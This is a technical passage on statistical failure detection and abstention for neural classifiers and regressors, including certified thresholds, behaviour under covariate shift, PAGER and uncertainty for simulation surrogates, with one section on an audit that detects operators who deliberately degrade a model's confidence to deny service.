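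The error rate measured in a bin is an estimate, so *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) puts a Clopper–Pearson interval around it. This interval contains every rate reasonably consistent with the observed number of errors. For 50 errors in 200 predictions, the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 32%. Each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate, so with ten bins the chance that at least one misses is much higher. The paper divides the 5% among the bins, which widens the example interval to about 17% to 34% and gives 95% confidence that all ten intervals contain their true rates. It uses these intervals to let a fast network answer some inputs in place of a slow one while limiting the loss of accuracy.

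### One output for noise and missing evidence

Many systems abstain if an input's novelty score, such as a feature distance, exceeds a threshold, and otherwise use the softmax probabilities. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, object that such systems can reject an unfamiliar input that is easy to classify. These systems also treat an input just above the threshold the same as one far above it.

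Their method, Unified Uncertainty Calibration (U2C), adds an "unfamiliar" class to a finished classifier:

1. Compute the novelty score $u(x)$ for every calibration image and find the 5% with the highest scores.
2. Change the labels of those images to "unfamiliar".
3. Fit a curve $\tau_u$ that turns the novelty score into an extra logit, choosing it to minimise cross-entropy on the relabelled set.
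4. Apply the softmax to the ordinary logits and the extra one together.

With two classes, logits of 3 and 1 and an extra logit of 0 give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If an unusual image raises the extra logit to 4, the probabilities become 0.26, 0.04 and 0.71. A familiar but ambiguous image with logits of 1 and 0.9 and an extra logit of −2 gets 0.51, 0.46 and 0.03. An operator can therefore see whether an image is ambiguous between the two known classes or provides little evidence for either.

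Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz compared U2C with the two-step rule on an ImageNet classifier. The results here use nearest-neighbour distance as the novelty score. Errors include abstaining on familiar classes and failing to abstain on new ones.

| Images | Error, two steps | Error, U2C | Calibration gap, two steps | Calibration gap, U2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet test | 27.4% | 27.1% | 7.3% | 6.5% |
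| Corrupted ImageNet | 72.7% | 73.7% | 55.0% | 56.6% |
| Artistic versions | 81.4% | 82.1% | 54.5% | 57.4% |
| New classes, similar (NINCO) | 73.3% | 68.2% | 35.1% | 31.0% |
| New classes, distinct (iNaturalist) | 58.5% | 51.1% | 19.6% | 14.6% |

U2C improved results on new classes but made them slightly worse on altered versions of familiar ones. The choice of novelty score mattered far more. The two-step rule with Mahalanobis distance had an error of only 16.5% on iNaturalist, but its error on corrupted images was 77.1%, worse than with nearest neighbours.

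U2C is calibrated only on familiar images, so the extra probability of 0.71 estimates the chance that an image belongs with the most unusual 5% of them, not the chance that it shows a new class. The chance of a new class depends on how often new classes occur, which we can't estimate from the calibration set. U2C abstains only when the extra logit is the largest, so it still labels an unfamiliar image if the network gives some class a larger logit.

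### Why intervals for single inputs stay wide

An operator might prefer an interval for each photograph, such as "the chance that this label is wrong is between 3% and 5%". Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved that no method can provide narrow intervals of this kind without assumptions about the data. The theorem applies to any yes-or-no outcome, including whether a prediction is wrong.

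The obstacle, which Dwork and colleagues describe, is that when no case appears twice, outcomes can't show whether the probabilities are fractions or all exactly 0 or 1. If every prediction had a 50% chance of being wrong, the calibration data would look the same as if a coin toss for each possible photograph had settled in advance whether the network gets it right.

A method that makes no assumptions must give valid intervals both in a world where the correct probability for each photograph is either 0 or 1 and in a world where it is 50% for every photograph. In the first world, the method can't tell whether 0 or 1 is correct for a given photograph, so at least 90% of its intervals must stretch from 0 to 1 for 95% of them to contain the correct value. It would give the same useless intervals in the second world.

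Barber's lower limit on the average length of 95% intervals is easy to calculate when every input has the same error probability $p$, up to one half:

$$\text{average length} \geq \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{0.05}{2p} & \text{if } p > 0.05 \\[2ex] \dfrac{p}{0.10} & \text{if } p \leq 0.05 \end{cases}$$

The formula gives a minimum interval length of 0.95 for an error probability of 50%, 0.75 for 10% and 0.20 for 2%. It doesn't depend on the number of calibration examples, so collecting more of them can't bring the length below this limit. The limit applies even though Barber requires 95% coverage only on average, not for every kind of input.

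Statisticians often avoid such results by assuming smoothness, meaning that similar inputs have similar probabilities. In *Towards Failure Detection With Statistical Guarantees*, a workshop talk from December 2025, Sammut explains why this assumption is hard to justify for error probabilities. Suppose two equally common classes follow bell curves centred at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a classifier switches labels at 0.5 instead of the ideal 0. Just below 0.5 its label is wrong 73% of the time, and just above it 27% of the time. The error probability jumps there even though both class distributions are smooth. It would be continuous only if the classifier switched labels where the best possible classifier does.

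The engineer knows where the classifier switches labels, and so could answer this objection by assuming smoothness separately on each side. The harder problem is that nobody can check whether error probabilities vary smoothly between one photograph and the next.

### Pooling inputs into cells

Sammut's alternative is to estimate error rates for groups of inputs, called cells. The method sorts each image's softmax probabilities from largest to smallest, so that a doubtful cat and an equally doubtful ship look alike, and uses a mixture of bell curves to group similar lists. It then counts errors in each cell on separate calibration data. If $N$ calibration images fall in a cell and a share $\hat\eta$ of them are wrong, the interval with confidence $1 - \alpha$ is

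$$\hat\eta \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2N}}$$

cut off at 0 and 1. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results can stray from its expected value.

With 20 errors among 500 cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% interval of 4% plus or minus 6.1 points, or 0 to 10.1%. Narrowing it to plus or minus one point would take about 18,400 cases in that cell alone. The interval is especially wide here because the inequality allows for as much random variation as a 50% error rate would produce. The Clopper–Pearson interval for the same count is about 2.5% to 6.1%.

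The detector withholds a prediction if the upper end of the interval for the prediction's cell reaches the tolerated error rate. If a cell's true error rate is at or above that limit, the chance that the detector wrongly accepts the cell is at most $\alpha$. However, the detector sometimes abstains unnecessarily. With a limit of 8%, it would reject the cell with 20 errors in 500, although it would accept the same cell using the Clopper–Pearson interval.

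On ImageNet, one cell for a vision transformer had an interval from 0 to 1.3%, which is precise enough to act on. Another cell had an interval from 38.8% to 84.6%. At 95% confidence, an interval that wide comes from only about 35 calibration images.

Sammut compared the cells with three heuristic scores: Doctor, which uses the squares of the softmax probabilities; ODIN, which combines a high temperature with a small change to the image; and Rel-U, which learns from labelled data which class confusions signal errors. These are the AUROCs for detecting errors:

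| Data and network | Cells | Doctor | ODIN | Rel-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 0.910 | 0.916 | 0.917 | 0.922 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 0.932 | 0.936 | 0.926 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 0.848 | 0.860 | 0.855 | 0.823 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 0.856 | 0.868 | 0.874 | 0.867 |
| ImageNet, ViT-Tiny | 0.846 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.803 |
| ImageNet, ViT-Base | 0.864 | 0.877 | 0.877 | 0.829 |

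The cells ranked errors 0.4 to 1.9 points worse than Doctor in every comparison, which is unsurprising because all the images in a cell get the same score. On AURC they matched Doctor in two of the six comparisons and beat it in the other four, so the intervals did little harm to the ranking. The guarantee covers each cell separately, so with 20 cells at 95% confidence, one interval may miss the true value on average.

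### Certifying a threshold

An operator often needs only a threshold that keeps the selective risk below a target, not an error rate for each cell. Suppose an engineer chooses one threshold in advance, and all $m$ calibration predictions above it are correct. If the true selective risk were 5%, the chance of seeing no errors would be $0.95^m$. This falls just below 5% at $m = 59$, so 59 error-free predictions certify a selective risk of at most 5% with 95% confidence.

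However, engineers usually try many thresholds, and the one that looks best may do so by chance. In ShiftGuard, Gogulapati fixed 315 candidate rules in advance, combining five scores, 21 thresholds for each score and three calibration set sizes. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of a false certificate among the rules, leaving about 0.016% for each. A rule then needs 171 error-free cases to be certified.

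When there are some errors, the upper bound $U$ on the risk solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{m}{i} U^i (1-U)^{m-i} = \frac{0.05}{315}$$

where $k$ is the number of errors among $m$ accepted predictions. The left-hand side is the chance of seeing $k$ errors or fewer if the true risk were $U$. With 1,000 calibration images, the chosen entropy threshold accepted 846, of which 15 were wrong. That is an error rate of 1.8% with a corrected upper bound of 4.03%, so the rule passed. For a single rule, the bound would have been about 2.7%.

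The table gives the share of test images that each score could accept with a certified risk of at most 5%.

| Score | 250 calibration images | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 70.79% | 80.36% | 84.80% |
| Entropy | 70.84% | 80.56% | 84.82% |
| MSP and entropy | 70.84% | 80.55% | 84.79% |
| Feature distance | none | none | 61.96% |
| All three | none | 67.67% | 80.61% |

Entropy's 84.82% came with a 2.05% error rate on the test images, well below the target, because the correction makes the bound conservative. With 250 images, neither score that used feature distance could certify any threshold. The 5,000 test images that each score ranked as most reliable included 8 errors for entropy, 34 for the combination of all three scores and 48 for distance alone. A score that ranks more errors near the top needs more labels to certify a threshold.

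Entropy's success with 250 calibration images was also partly luck. A single error raises the number of accepted images needed from 171 to 220, so a threshold that accepts about 71% of the 250, or some 177 images, can pass only if it accepts no errors. Entropy's error rate on the test images was 0.61% at 70% coverage, so the chance of finding no errors among 177 images is only about one in three. With a different 250 images, probably no threshold would have passed.

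Testing fewer candidate rules would reduce the number of error-free cases needed. A team that had chosen entropy and one calibration set beforehand would have had 21 rules to test, and 118 error-free cases would have been enough. All of these results come from one dataset, one network and one training seed, and Gogulapati tested no shifted images. The study used a simple distance from the average features of the predicted class, so another distance might work better.

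### When the threshold has no guarantee

Many teams choose the lowest threshold that meets the target on their tuning data. *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (Bacellar, September 2026) measured how often this works. It tested a retrieval system that searches for passages to answer questions that need more than one source, using a logistic score to predict whether the system had found all the passages needed. The retrieval system failed on 40.7% of 1,000 questions. Bacellar randomly split the questions in half 2,000 times, each time choosing the threshold on one half and measuring the selective risk on the other.

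The alternative, Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR), searches for a threshold by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. With 500 questions it tests at most nine thresholds, so it needs a much smaller correction for multiple testing than a method that tests 315 rules. Bacellar set the allowed chance of missing the target at 10%.

| Target risk | Missed, simple rule | Coverage, simple rule | Missed, SGR | Coverage, SGR | No threshold certified, SGR |
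|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56.1% | 79.5% | 6.3% | 64.1% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 60.7% | 67.5% | 7.3% | 42.2% | 5.8% |
| 20% | 64.0% | 51.4% | 6.5% | 9.0% | 60.0% |
| 15% | 67.3% | 35.4% | 3.9% | 0.8% | 93.3% |

The simple rule missed its target more than half the time. It picks a threshold whose measured risk only just meets the target, and even an unbiased measurement would underestimate the true risk about half the time. Searching through many thresholds makes this worse, because it favours those whose measured risk is low by chance. SGR kept its misses below 10%, but at strict targets it usually rejected every input. Technically, its proof also requires separate data for fitting the score and choosing the threshold, whereas Bacellar used the same half of the data for both.

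The engineer can instead test thresholds in a fixed order, usually from strict to loose, and stop at the first failure, which avoids dividing the permitted chance of error. This procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most the permitted 10%. In Bacellar's experiment, this gave coverage of 49% to 71% at risk targets of 25% and 30%, but the measured risk exceeded the target in 13% to 21% of splits. Bacellar attributes the excess to sampling noise, since each measurement used only about 250 answered questions.

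### How many labels a certificate takes

A valid procedure can still fail to certify a safe threshold. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many accepted calibration examples give an 80% chance of certifying such a threshold when the target is at most 10% errors. If the true error rate is 5%, certifying one group of inputs takes 179 examples. Certifying 50 groups at once, such as 50 kinds of patient, takes 450 per group, or 22,500 in total.

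The margin between the true error rate and the 10% limit affects the number of examples needed much more than the number of groups does. If the true error rate is 9%, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407 examples, because telling 9% from 10% takes a lot of data. A better network or a stricter threshold may therefore cost less than labeling more examples.

Merging small groups also helps, though a merged group with a 5% error rate can contain a smaller group with a 15% error rate. Priye and colleagues looked for the mergers that would allow the most inputs to be certified. In simulations with known error rates, the best mergers raised coverage by an average of 15.7 points over a simple method that balances the amount of data in each group. When the error rates had to be estimated, the gain fell to 0.5 points. Setting aside some of the planning data to choose between candidate mergers raised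 the gain to 6.0 points, but balanced groups formed in random order came almost as close to the optimum.

### When the data change

All of these guarantees assume that new inputs come from the same source as the calibration set. Suppose 80% of the accepted calibration images were taken in daylight, with a 1% error rate, and 20% at night, with a 10% error rate. The selective risk is 2.8%, and a large enough calibration set would let us certify that it is below 5%. In winter the proportions reverse. The network, the scores and the threshold stay the same, but the risk rises to 8.2%, so the certified bound no longer holds.

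This is covariate shift, since only the mix of inputs has changed, and weighting the calibration images can correct for it. Each image gets a weight $w$ equal to how common such images are in use divided by how common they are in the calibration set. Here that is 0.25 for daylight and 4 for night. With $a_i = 1$ for an accepted prediction and $e_i = 1$ for a wrong one, the corrected risk is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\, a_i\, e_i}{\sum_i w_i\, a_i}$$

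which gives the right 8.2%. The estimate is less precise, however, because a few heavily weighted night images now dominate it. By a common rule of thumb, 1,000 weighted images are worth only about 308 ordinary ones. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that large weights may require larger calibration samples, and that capping them makes the estimate steadier but generally biased. If the calibration set contains no night images at all, weighting can't help.

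Guarantees can still hold when the weights are known. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) uses the weights to compute a number $E$ for each new input. The average of $E$ is at most 1 when inputs with correct predictions are counted as zero. The system answers only when $E$ is at least 20, so each wrong answer adds at least 20 to the total being averaged. Wrong answers can therefore make up at most 5% of all inputs, including those the system doesn't answer. If it answers half its inputs, up to 10% of its answers could still be wrong.

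An operator rarely knows the weights and has to estimate them from unlabelled inputs. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that must answer a minimum share of inputs as well as stay safe, since a system can otherwise stay safe by hardly ever answering. It proves that if the operator knows only an upper limit on the weights, no procedure can reliably certify both safety and the minimum share for every possible shift, however much data it has. Certifying both is possible if the shift changes only how common certain groups of inputs are and the operator has defined those groups in advance.

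Certification remains difficult in practice. Across 1,024 simulated settings, the method of Liu and colleagues issued certificates in 583 with known weights but in only 8 with estimated weights. None of these certificates was false. Three methods without a joint guarantee violated their stated guarantees by a statistically significant margin in 40, 108 and 662 settings. When Liu and colleagues tried to certify a system that had moved from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories, their method issued no certificate.

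Error probabilities without a guarantee also become less reliable under shift, but the choice of calibration method can limit this. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as mammograms from a new scanner and wildlife cameras in new places. For single networks, adding a few unrelated images (photographs of textures) to the calibration set helped most. This improved both temperature scaling and isotonic regression under shift, but often worsened calibration on familiar data. Newer methods designed for shifted data did not necessarily do better than these simpler ones. Ensembles did best when each member was calibrated without the texture images before averaging.

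None of this helps under concept shift, when the right label for an input changes, because the calibration labels may be out of date.

### Abstaining on purpose

An operator can also misuse abstention to refuse service to chosen people. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) trained a loan model to give low confidence for applicants under 35 with low credit scores who wanted money for home improvements. The model still predicted correctly for about 94% of them, and its overall accuracy stayed at 92%, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the problem. But a lender using the model could send these applicants to a slow manual review because of the low confidence.

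An audit of calibration can expose this, because the model is right far more often than its confidence implies. In the loan example, the calibration gap rose from 0.9% to 2.9%. Rabanser and colleagues add a cryptographic proof that lets an auditor verify the gap without seeing the model's weights. The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model but more than five minutes per image for a network that estimates age from faces. The audit works only if its data include enough people from the affected group. A large gap is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove intent, since models can also be badly calibrated by accident.

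## What counts as failure when the output is a number?

A predicted number is nearly always slightly off, so it can't simply be marked right or wrong like a class label. If a network predicts a 40-minute delivery and it takes 43, the error matters to someone with a train to catch but hardly to someone at home all day. The operator can't determine from the data alone how large an error counts as failure, and so has to set a limit or use a detector that doesn't need one.

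### Tolerances and expected errors

The simplest limit is a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A prediction $\hat y$ fails if $|y - \hat y| > \varepsilon$, where $y$ is the true value. Every prediction is then right or wrong, so Chow's rule, the AUROC and certified thresholds apply as they do to classifiers.

The choice of tolerance can change which inputs look risky. Suppose a network is always 3 minutes off on route A, while on route B it is exactly right nine times in ten and 10 minutes off the tenth time.

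| Measure | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, tolerance of 2 minutes | 100% | 10% |
| Failure rate, tolerance of 5 minutes | 0% | 10% |
| Average absolute error | 3 | 1 |
| Average squared error | 9 | 10 |

Route B is safer by two of these measures and riskier by the other two, so no single ranking suits every use.

A detector can also rank inputs by expected error without a tolerance. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines selective risk as the average loss over accepted forecasts, which replaces the error rate. The operator then chooses a risk target or a coverage. In *Distributional regression with reject option*, Dombry and Zaoui (2025) fix the share of rejected inputs and prove that the best rule is still a threshold on one uncertainty function.

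With squared loss, the expected error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(x))^2 \mid x\big] = \sigma^2(x) + \big(f(x) - \mu(x)\big)^2$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the true average for input $x$, $\sigma^2(x)$ is the variance of the noise around it, and $f(x)$ is the prediction. If delivery times to one address have a standard deviation of 10 minutes and the prediction is 2 minutes from the true average, the expected squared error is $100 + 4 = 104$.

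*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) counts only the part of the loss that a perfectly informed predictor would avoid, which is 4 in this example. If the penalty for abstaining is 25, the predictor abstains under the usual rule but answers under this one. Answering makes sense for a user who wants the best available forecast, but the person with a train to catch is harmed by the noise as well as by the avoidable error.

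### Inside the training data, between it and beyond it

Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *PAGER*, describe a failure detector for networks that predict numbers. They distinguish three kinds of input. Suppose a network learned flat prices from small flats in the city centre and large flats in the suburbs:

- Another small flat in the centre is in-distribution, because the training data cover flats like it.
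- A large flat in the centre is out-of-support. Its size and location are both familiar, but the training data never combine them. With only one input variable, an out-of-support input falls in a gap between training values.
- An aircraft hangar is out-of-distribution, because it lies outside the space of inputs that the network was meant to handle.

The boundaries are partly a matter of judgement. Twenty training points on a line leave 19 gaps, and someone has to decide how wide a gap must be to count.

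None of these categories determines the size of the error. The network may predict prices accurately for large central flats if price depends on size and location in a simple way. It may also do badly on familiar flats if similar ones sell for very different prices.

### DEUP and Data-SUITE

A common way to estimate missing knowledge is to measure how much several models disagree. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, object that this misses any mistake the models share. Their method, direct epistemic uncertainty prediction (DEUP), learns from the errors themselves:

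1. Run the trained network on held-out examples and record the loss on each.
2. Train a second model to predict that loss from the input.
3. Subtract an estimate of the noise, if one is available.

In the delivery example, a perfect second model would predict 104, and subtracting the noise would leave 4. The 4 helps in choosing where to collect more data, but a detector of large errors should use the full 104.

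DEUP can learn only from the kinds of error in its held-out data. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) applied it to a model that ranks shares by expected return. The predicted errors correlated only weakly with the real ones (about 0.19). The rankings also got worse from 2024 as previously useful inputs became less predictive, and the paper uses a separate check on the whole model to catch that kind of change.

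*Data-SUITE* (Seedat, Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) examines only the inputs. It reconstructs each value in a table row from a compressed version of the row and puts a 95% interval around the reconstruction. If a patient's record gives an age of 30 but the interval is 60 to 75, the age is inconsistent with the rest of the record. The method flags a row when more than half its values fall outside their intervals, and treats wide intervals as a sign of uncertainty.

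Data-SUITE never uses the network or its target, so it gives an input the same score whether the network predicts it well or badly. Seedat and colleagues designed it to find odd rows within the training distribution. The rows it flagged overlapped by only 1% to 18% with those standard outlier detectors found.

### Anchored training

PAGER obtains two scores from one network, which must be trained with a method called anchoring. *Single Model Uncertainty Estimation via Stochastic Data Centering* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method. Each training step pairs an input $x$ with a randomly chosen training example $r$, the anchor. The network receives the anchor and the difference, $[r,\, x - r]$, and learns to predict the target of $x$.

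If floor area is the only input, a flat of 80 square metres becomes (50, 30) with an anchor of 50 and (100, −20) with an anchor of 100. The network is trained to predict the same price for both. To price a new flat, the detector runs the network with 10 to 20 anchors. It uses the average of the resulting prices as the prediction and their standard deviation as the uncertainty. If three anchors give prices of 295,000, 300,000 and 305,000 euros, the prediction is 300,000 euros and the uncertainty is 5,000 euros.

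Training makes the answers agree on the training examples, but nothing forces them to agree elsewhere. The 2022 paper explains the disagreement with a theory of very wide networks, in which predictions depend on products between inputs. Subtracting an anchor $c$ from every input changes those products:

$$(x_i - c)\cdot(x_j - c) = x_i \cdot x_j - c\cdot(x_i + x_j - c)$$

Subtracting an anchor of 1 from inputs of 2 and 3 reduces their product from 6 to 2 but leaves them 1 apart. Each anchor therefore leads to a slightly different fitted function, much as each random start does in an ensemble.

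### Reverse anchoring

PAGER's other score swaps the two roles. It uses the new input $x$ as the anchor and asks the network for the target of a training example $r$, which is already known. For the 80-square-metre flat and a training flat of 50 square metres that sold for 200,000 euros, the network receives (80, −30). If it returns 212,000, the discrepancy is 12,000. PAGER repeats this with, for example, 100 training examples and keeps the largest discrepancy:

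$$s(x) = \max_r \big|\, y_r - F([x,\, r - x]) \,\big|$$

This score, called non-conformity, requires no label for $x$. It tests whether the network works properly with $x$ as a reference point, not whether the prediction for $x$ is accurate. Taking the maximum makes the score sensitive to bad training labels. If one of the 100 prices is wrong by 100,000 euros, nearly every new flat may get a score of about 100,000, which hides smaller differences between them.

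A slower version alters $x$ until the network returns the known target, and uses how far $x$ moved as the score. Another network keeps the altered input realistic. Scoring 1,000 inputs took 40.9 seconds with this version, 1.55 seconds with the fast one, 18.2 seconds with DEUP and 29.8 seconds with Data-SUITE.

PAGER then sorts a batch of inputs into four groups. "Spread" here means the standard deviation over anchors.

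| | Lower three quarters of non-conformity | Top quarter of non-conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter of spread | In-distribution | Low risk |
| Middle half of spread | Low risk | Moderate risk |
| Top quarter of spread | Moderate risk | High risk |

### A small spread with a large error

Thiagarajan and colleagues illustrate the need for two scores with a function of one variable. It equals $x^2$ except between 2.25 and 3.01, where it drops to $x^2 - 20$. In one experiment, the training data had a gap from about 2.2 to 2.7. Predictions made there with different anchors were close to each other but far from the true function. At $x = 2.5$ the true value is −13.75, so a network that continued the curve $x^2$ would predict 6.25 and be wrong by 20.

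PAGER placed these inputs in the moderate-risk group because of their non-conformity. But it could not have detected the drop within the gap, because the training data, the network and both scores would have been the same if the function had followed $x^2$ there. In that case, a flag on an accurate prediction would have been a false alarm. The score can indicate that the network behaves unusually around an input, but checking whether the prediction is wrong requires a label from inside the gap.

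### How PAGER compared with DEUP and Data-SUITE

Thiagarajan and colleagues count an input as a missed high-risk case if its error is among the largest 20% in the test set but the detector puts it in one of the two safest groups. The table gives missed cases as a percentage of the inputs in those two groups. Sorting inputs at random would give 20% on average.

| Detector | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Function 4 |
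|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEUP | 6.19 | 6.56 | 16.57 | 27.13 |
| Data-SUITE | 14.03 | 8.8 | 16.31 | 7.2 |
| Spread over anchors only | 5.95 | 5.37 | 14.49 | 11.80 |
| Non-conformity only | 6.19 | 2.26 | 13.73 | 8.84 |
| PAGER, fast version | 5.61 | 0.0 | 11.63 | 2.40 |
| PAGER, slow version | 4.79 | 5.59 | 8.43 | 5.59 |

Function 4 oscillates rapidly, and DEUP did worse on it than random sorting. With 200 test points, PAGER's 2.40% is about 3 misses among 125 points. Combining the two scores helped much less on function 1, which has a sudden drop. The fast version missed 5.61% there, and the spread alone missed 5.95%.

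The advantage also held on nine larger problems, such as predicting aircraft noise and how strongly drugs bind to their targets. The researchers ran two tests on each problem, withholding a middle range of target values from training in one and the highest 30% in the other. PAGER's fast version missed fewer high-risk cases than both competitors in 17 of the 18 tests. On average it missed 5.6%, compared with 12.4% for DEUP and 15.5% for Data-SUITE.

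PAGER's groups still overlapped heavily. To measure this, Thiagarajan and colleagues divide the 90th-percentile error in the in-distribution group by the 10th-percentile error in the low-risk group. A ratio below 1 would mean the groups were almost completely separate. On function 4, the ratio was 12.05 for PAGER, 89.51 for Data-SUITE and 169.54 for DEUP. They also count false alarms, which are inputs placed in the two riskiest groups even though their errors are among the smallest fifth. On the same function, PAGER's fast version had slightly more false alarms than Data-SUITE (6.67% against 5.33%).

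The comparison with DEUP may not be entirely fair. DEUP needs held-out errors, and its main result on the drug problem reappears in a later test labelled as having no extra calibration data. Adding such data helped both methods:

| Missed high-risk cases | DEUP | DEUP, extra data | PAGER | PAGER, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug binding | 19.23 | 12.95 | 6.67 | 3.88 |
| Angle of rotated CIFAR-10 images | 14.90 | 4.64 | 3.34 | 2.59 |

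PAGER still performed better, but its lead on the rotated images shrank from 11.6 points to 2.1. An operator with many labelled examples therefore has less to gain from it.

### What PAGER requires

PAGER can't score a network that was trained without anchors, because such a network has no input for one. Training with anchors doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. On three image tasks, anchored networks were at least as accurate as ordinary ones, including on target values absent from training.

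Retraining the whole network may also be unnecessary. Thiagarajan and colleagues froze an ordinary network's feature layers and trained only a new anchored output layer. On rotated images, the results were similar to those of full anchoring. *Accurate and Scalable Estimation of Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) likewise applies anchors at a late layer so it can use pretrained networks. Both approaches still need training data and access to the features, and feature collapse remains a risk.

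The grouping rule is a more serious limitation. PAGER sets its cutoffs at fixed percentages of the test batch, so the groups show only how inputs compare with one another. Judging by the reported figures, it seems to rank non-conformity separately within each band of spread. In that case, a quarter of the top quarter of every batch, or 6.25%, is "high risk". Out of 1,000 flats, about 62 would be labelled "high risk" even if the network priced every flat to within one euro, and about 188 would be labelled "in-distribution" even if every price were wildly wrong. An input can also change groups when the rest of the batch changes.

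The evaluation has the same limitation, because it counts a case as high-risk if its error is among the largest fifth, however small that error is.

Some planned uses need a decision on each input as it arrives. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California, its scientists have begun to use PAGER in simulations where a network replaces part of the physics. If PAGER detects a failure at one time step, the simulation runs the physics code for that step instead. A rule that always flags the same share of a batch would flag some steps even if every step so far had been safe.

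An engineer could compute the cutoffs once, on a reference batch of ordinary inputs, and keep them fixed. This needs no labels, and a batch of less familiar inputs would then have more cases in the high-risk group. But the cutoffs would still have no connection to the size of the error. To connect them, the engineer needs an error tolerance and labelled calibration examples, including some from any gaps where the system has to work. The engineer can then certify cutoffs as for a classifier.

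### Networks that replace simulations

A physical simulation can supply those labels, but the calculation is slow. Many simulations also return the same result whenever they run with the same input. NVIDIA's *Uncertainty Quantification*, a guide for engineers, points out that such data contain no noise, so a "noise" term fitted to them measures what the network fails to reproduce. DEUP would therefore have no noise to subtract from its error estimate.

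Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested detectors on a network that predicts how a fluid moves. It learned from flow past a cylinder, which sheds a trail of vortices. One part, the autoencoder, compresses the velocities, and another predicts the next time step. They compared an ensemble of six networks with two methods that need only one:

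- A Gaussian process, like SNGP, grows less certain as an input's features move away from the training examples.
- Evidential learning trains the network to output a distribution over possible averages and variances, so that one run gives both a prediction and its uncertainty.

The table gives the AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar flows, first with the autoencoder alone and then with the full network.

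| Unfamiliar flow | Ensemble | Gaussian process | Evidential learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same flow, farther from the cylinder | 0.952, then 0.541 | 0.998, then 1.000 | 0.615, then 0.988 |
| Steady flow between two plates | 1.000, then 0.574 | 1.000, then 1.000 | 0.718, then 0.964 |
| Random numbers | 1.000, then 0.720 | 1.000, then 1.000 | 0.783, then 0.999 |

The ensemble probably collapsed because all its time-step networks had been trained with the same autoencoder, so they didn't fit the other autoencoders. Ebert and colleagues expect that training each time-step network together with its own autoencoder would help.

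The Gaussian process's near-perfect results are also less impressive than they look, because Ebert and colleagues chose its settings partly by how well they separated unfamiliar test flows. A new kind of flow would be a harder test. The Gaussian process also rated the flow between plates as more unfamiliar than random numbers, although that flow is simple and the network may still predict it well.

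Ensembles can fail on familiar designs too. Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, predicted how far a point on a car's bumper beam moves in a crash. Ten networks had an average error of 2.89%, but their 95% bands contained the simulated position at only 42.2% of time steps. In one crash the figure was 5%, because nine of the ten networks gave nearly the same wrong answer. Lahlou and colleagues warned about this shared mistake.

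Dropout sampling with learned dropout rates had a larger error, 4.50%, but its bands contained the simulated position at every time step. Chavare concludes that only this method gave trustworthy uncertainty. But there were only five test crashes, and the average width of the bands varied only from 12.6 to 15.3 millimetres. The crash with the narrowest band had an above-average error, so the widths gave little indication of which crash predictions were worst.

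An engineer can widen bands that are too narrow by multiplying them by a constant fitted on held-out cases. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, did this for networks that predict the air pressure and friction on a car's surface. On familiar body shapes, it brought coverage close to the intended level. To check whether uncertainty keeps up with error on unfamiliar shapes, they use a growth ratio:

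$$\text{growth ratio} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{new}} / \sigma_{\text{familiar}}}{\text{error}_{\text{new}} / \text{error}_{\text{familiar}}}$$

If the error triples while the uncertainty only doubles, the ratio of the uncertainty's growth factor to the error's is 0.67. Multiplying every uncertainty by the same constant doesn't change this ratio, so a rescaling fitted on familiar cases can't fix it. *ELMO* (2026), which presents a model that replaces a simulation of fusion plasma, acknowledges that its calibration checks covered only familiar inputs.

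Tangsali and colleagues also show that the error depends on which number the engineer needs. They trained their networks only on cars with sloping backs. For a network without an uncertainty method, moving to estate cars raised the pressure error by about a third but more than doubled the drag error, from 4.4% to 9.7%. On saloon cars, also absent from training, the drag error fell slightly to 4.0%. A detector that rejected every unfamiliar body shape would have discarded these good drag predictions.

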